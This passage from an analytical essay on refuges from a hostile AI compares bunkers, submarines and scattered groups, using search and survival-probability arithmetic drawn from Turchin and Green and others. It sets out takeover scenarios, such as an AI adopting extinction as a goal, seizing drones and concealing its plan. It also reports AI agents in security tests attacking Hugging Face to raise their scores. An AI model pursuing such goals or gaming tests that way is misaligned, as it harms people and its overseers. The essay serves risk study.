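Even a highly intelligent AI would need sensors that can detect a refuge and machines that can reach it. Vermeer's team found that to wipe out humanity, an AI would have to adopt extinction as a goal, gain control of the necessary physical systems, and get people to help it and conceal what it was doing. It would also have to keep running without human support, because killing everyone would take further action after society had begun to collapse. An AI that killed power station maintenance workers too early might lose its sensors before it found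 the last survivors.

Turchin and Green describe a more limited danger that fits this reply. A computer virus with some elements of AI might turn military drones, self-driving cars and household robots against people. The machines would stop when they ran out of energy and could not make replacements, so people in a submarine in a remote part of the ocean, or on an island with no robots, could outlast them. This is the AI danger that most resembles a Cold War attack, because the violence would end by itself.

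Turchin and Green suggest that a hostile AI might decide that hunting small groups in remote places would take too many resources if the groups posed no immediate threat, though that decision could change over time. Remoteness alone does not prevent a search. German ships used uninhabited islands as secret bases during the Second World War, and the Allies later sent cruisers to check Kerguelen, in the far south of the Indian Ocean.

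This reply raises a problem for refuges, which exist so that people can rebuild. A few families in hiding may be harmless enough to ignore. Once they clear fields, restart workshops and look for other survivors, they are easier to notice and may look like a threat. An AI that tolerated people only while they were powerless would let them survive in a refuge but stop them from rebuilding.

An AI might also attack survivors without searching for each of them. The Sociable quotes the RAND report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, as saying that an engineered pathogen might not have to be more than 99 percent lethal if nuclear strikes then hit the surviving population centres. Towns that had kept the disease out by closing their roads would be obvious targets for those strikes, unlike a small group that no one knew about.

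### How many machines a search would take

The time needed to search for people depends heavily on the searcher's equipment. By a rough calculation, a drone that flies nonstop at 100 kilometres an hour and inspects a strip one kilometre wide would cover 876,000 square kilometres in a year. The earth's land surface is about 149 million square kilometres, so one drone would need 170 years to inspect all of it once, and 1,000 drones would need about two months.

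Searchers can inspect a place without recognising what is there, as the Scud hunters found in 1991. If each pass has a 10 percent chance of revealing a well-hidden refuge, 83 drones would have about a 5 percent chance of finding it in a given year. If better concealment cuts the chance per pass to 1 percent, the searcher would need about 870 drones for the same result. Making a refuge ten times harder to notice therefore protects its occupants about as much as destroying nine-tenths of the drones.

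All of these inputs are illustrative. They leave out satellites, which would help the searcher, and breakdowns and bad weather, which would hinder it. Even 870 drones would be few for an AI that controlled working factories, but a failing one might not be able to keep that many in the air. Estimates of the danger therefore depend heavily on whether the AI can build and maintain machines without people.

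### How far the case for moving carries over

Turchin and Green prefer submarines to Cold War bunkers because the bunkers are in known places, would be targets in a war and cannot move away from a disaster. They do not extend this comparison to an AI that searches for survivors. Doing so means extrapolating from the Cold War record, and surviving a nuclear attack differs in several ways from surviving such an AI.

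The most important difference is time. A command post had to outlast an attack of hours or days, while a refuge from a hostile AI may have to last for decades. If the chance of discovery were 5 percent a year, a post hidden for 30 days would have about a 0.4 percent chance of being found, and a refuge hidden for 30 years would have a 79 percent chance.

Unlike a Cold War missile, an AI's drones could keep looking for a moving group and then follow it. Moving still helps against a search that covers the map square by square, because the group can slip back into an area the drones have already checked. It helps little if the drones keep rechecking areas at random, and a moving group may be easier to notice than one that stays under a roof.

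Moving also uses fuel and wears out equipment. Aircraft are the best mobile command posts in the first half hour, but they cannot stay in the air for a week. A truck convoy needs diesel and leaves tracks. A nuclear submarine can keep going far longer because its reactor can run for many years, but Turchin and Green found that none is known to have stayed submerged for more than about three months. They think one could manage at most five years without an overhaul in port.

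They worked out the supplies for an American Ohio-class submarine, which carries 155 people. Removing its 24 missiles would free up about 1,416 tons, enough for five years of food, medicine and spare parts at 5 kilograms per person per day. They suggested that a refuge submarine could reduce wear on its engines by sitting still in deep water close to its port. The most promising mobile refuge would therefore last longest if it hardly moved, but a searcher would have good reason to look for it near its port.

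A refuge has a large advantage over a command post because it does not have to send orders. Transmissions gave away Russian headquarters in Ukraine, and vulnerable antennas were the main objection to the deep bunker beneath Washington. People in a refuge can listen to the radio without transmitting. This removes much of the old case against fixed posts, but people who stay silent cannot ask whether the danger has passed. Turchin and Green propose that a refuge submarine normally broadcast a signal marking it as peaceful, which its crew could switch off when they need to hide.

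Hardening helps less once the enemy has found the site. A command bunker that survived the first few explosions might have had time to send its order, and after that its loss mattered less. A refuge has to keep protecting people, so it gains little from surviving the first attack if the attacker can return with a larger bomb, or block the air intakes and wait. Depth still helps keep out fallout and hide people from sensors on the surface.

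Heat is also a problem for deep shelters. According to Turchin and Green, rock warms by about 25°C per kilometre of depth, which makes a sealed bunker deeper than a kilometre extremely difficult to run. The bunker McNamara considered for Washington would have been slightly deeper than that, but its occupants had to last only 30 days. *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes* (Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra, 2015) proposes carrying the waste heat away through networks of pipes and choosing sites in ice or near running groundwater. That would keep the occupants cool, but a searcher could find them by a patch of melted snow or an unusually warm stream.

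Getting to shelter in time could be as hard as it was for an American president. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the New Yorker in 2016 that he had guns, gold, antibiotics, gas masks and land in California he could fly to (Dupré, 2025, *Numerous Billionaires Preparing for End of Society*). To fly there, he would need a warning he believed and a working aircraft. A disease might spread widely before anyone fell ill, and if people lost control to AI gradually, there might never be an obvious day to leave. People could avoid depending on warning, as Looking Glass did, only by living in the refuge all the time.

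### Thirty years of hiding

Suppose that a hidden group has a 5 percent chance of being found each year, that discovery means death, and that nothing else kills the group. Its chance of lasting 30 years is then 0.95³⁰, or about 21 percent. If there are 20 such groups, and the discovery of one doesn't affect the others' chances of being found, the chance that at least one lasts 30 years is 1 − (1 − 0.21)²⁰, or about 99 percent.

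| Yearly chance of discovery | Years in hiding | One group survives | At least one of 20 independent groups survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 30 | 74 percent | more than 99.9 percent |
| 5 percent | 30 | 21 percent | 99 percent |
| 10 percent | 30 | 4 percent | 58 percent |
| 5 percent | 100 | 0.6 percent | 11 percent |

The 5 percent figure is an assumption. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that there is no scientific way to determine the odds of AI killing everyone. The odds of an AI finding one particular group are no easier to estimate.

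The risk is also unlikely to stay constant. If it starts at 5 percent a year and halves every five years because the machines are wearing out, one group has a 61 percent chance of lasting 30 years. If it starts at 1 percent a year but doubles every five years because the AI is building more machines, the chance is 3 percent. A refuge from a searching AI works well only if the danger outside fades, as it does outside a fallout shelter.

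Keeping the groups' risks independent matters even more. If the whole risk comes from something the groups share, such as a master list or a new sensor that can detect all of them, either all of them survive or none do, and the chance that any group survives 30 years falls from 99 percent to 21 percent. Even if only 1 percentage point of the 5 percent yearly risk comes from a leak that would expose everyone, the chance for 20 groups is 74 percent, and adding hundreds more would hardly raise it. Cutting that shared risk to 0.1 percent a year would raise the maximum chance to 97 percent.

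Such a leak could happen if the groups bought filters from the same company, used the same architect or appeared in the same donor's accounts. Huxiu (2026) says Wired reporters learned about an underground shelter at Mark Zuckerberg's estate in Hawaii from planning documents. Turchin and Green's paper discusses which existing islands would make good refuges, and an AI could read it. AI agents have also shown they can get into other organisations' systems. The Korea Daily reports that about 700 agents in OpenAI's internal security tests took part in attacks on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data, to raise their test scores.

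The obvious precaution is to keep the groups from knowing about one another. Britain's PYTHON plan did not go that far, because its groups were supposed to join up after about a month. This secrecy would be difficult to arrange, since whoever pays for 20 refuges usually knows where they are. Groups that started separately, with different founders and suppliers, would be more independent than groups set up by one well-organised programme.

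Not knowing where the others are would make it harder for the groups to reunite later. Turchin and Green cite a rule of thumb from ecology that a population needs about 50 members to get through a short crisis and about 500 to stay healthy in the long run. If each of the 20 groups has 100 people, at least five groups have to survive to reach 500. With a 5 percent yearly risk of discovery for each group, the chance that five or more last 30 years is only about 43 percent. The survivors would then have to find each other before an AI found them. Larger groups would ease this problem, but they would need more food and make more noise.

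### Bunkers, submarines and scattered groups compared

The seven criteria that the Joint Chiefs drew up in 1965 for command posts also work for refuges, though some change meaning. Staff support becomes the number and skills of the people inside, and communications matter mainly for listening and finding other survivors. The table gives survivability two rows because it depends so much on whether anything is searching for the refuge. Most of the entries are judgements based on the evidence above, not measurements.

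| Criterion | Fixed bunker | Nuclear submarine | 20 scattered groups on land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survivability, no search | Good, if sealed and stocked | Good | Good for some, since conditions vary |
| Survivability, active search | Poor once anyone knows the site | Good at first, poor once it needs a port | Best, if the groups share no weakness |
| Accessibility | Good only if close by or always occupied | Poor for anyone not already aboard | Good if members live there |
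| Endurance | As long as its stores last | About 5 years | Decades, if they can grow food unnoticed |
| People and skills | Up to several hundred | 155 on an Ohio-class submarine | About 100 in each group |
| Communications | Can listen through an antenna | Can listen, but poorly at depth | Can listen; contact between groups is risky |
| Flexibility | Low | High, since it can leave a stricken region | High overall, low for each group |
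| Cost | Thousands of dollars to hundreds of millions | $100 million to $1 billion to convert an old one | Low per group, but paid 20 times |

If nothing is searching for the occupants, a plain fixed shelter works well and there is little reason to pay for mobility. The occupants need clean air and food, and perhaps a wall to keep out desperate neighbours. A submarine is better at avoiding a contaminated region, and Turchin and Green argue that hostile survivors couldn't reach one on patrol. But they estimate a 1 to 10 percent chance that a submarine refuge would save humanity, even in a catastrophe suited to one.

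The scattered groups do better than the other options against an active search, but food is their weak point. Thirty years of dry rice for 100 people, at the minimum of 600 grams each a day given by Turchin and Green, weighs about 660 tonnes. Buying and moving that much leaves records. Growing food avoids the delivery, but fields are visible from the air. Baum and colleagues favour chemical food synthesis, which would need no fields but would depend on equipment that a small group might not be able to repair. People who already farm or fish in remote places have an advantage because their way of life doesn't look like hiding.

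Submarines are the strongest case for mobility because they combine movement with concealment and carry their own power. A submarine would suit a robot mutiny that ended on its own within a year or two. If the AI kept searching for longer, the submarine would have to take its crew somewhere else. Turchin and Green suggest giving each submarine a port island with docks, supplies and fertile land. They estimate that a fleet of about ten purpose-built submarines would cost around $100 billion, or $200 billion with the islands. Crews could live ashore on the islands, but each island would be another fixed site to keep secret for decades.

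Turchin and Green call refuges only a "Plan B" and worry that a large programme could draw funds away from work on safe AI. Beckstead suspects that ordinary work on biosecurity and nuclear security, or on ways of producing food quickly after a disaster, would do more good. Vermeer recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, limiting the most dangerous greenhouse gases, improving surveillance for pandemics and researching AI safety. Most of these measures reduce the harm an AI could do without hunting people down, and refuges are also most likely to work against that kind of harm.
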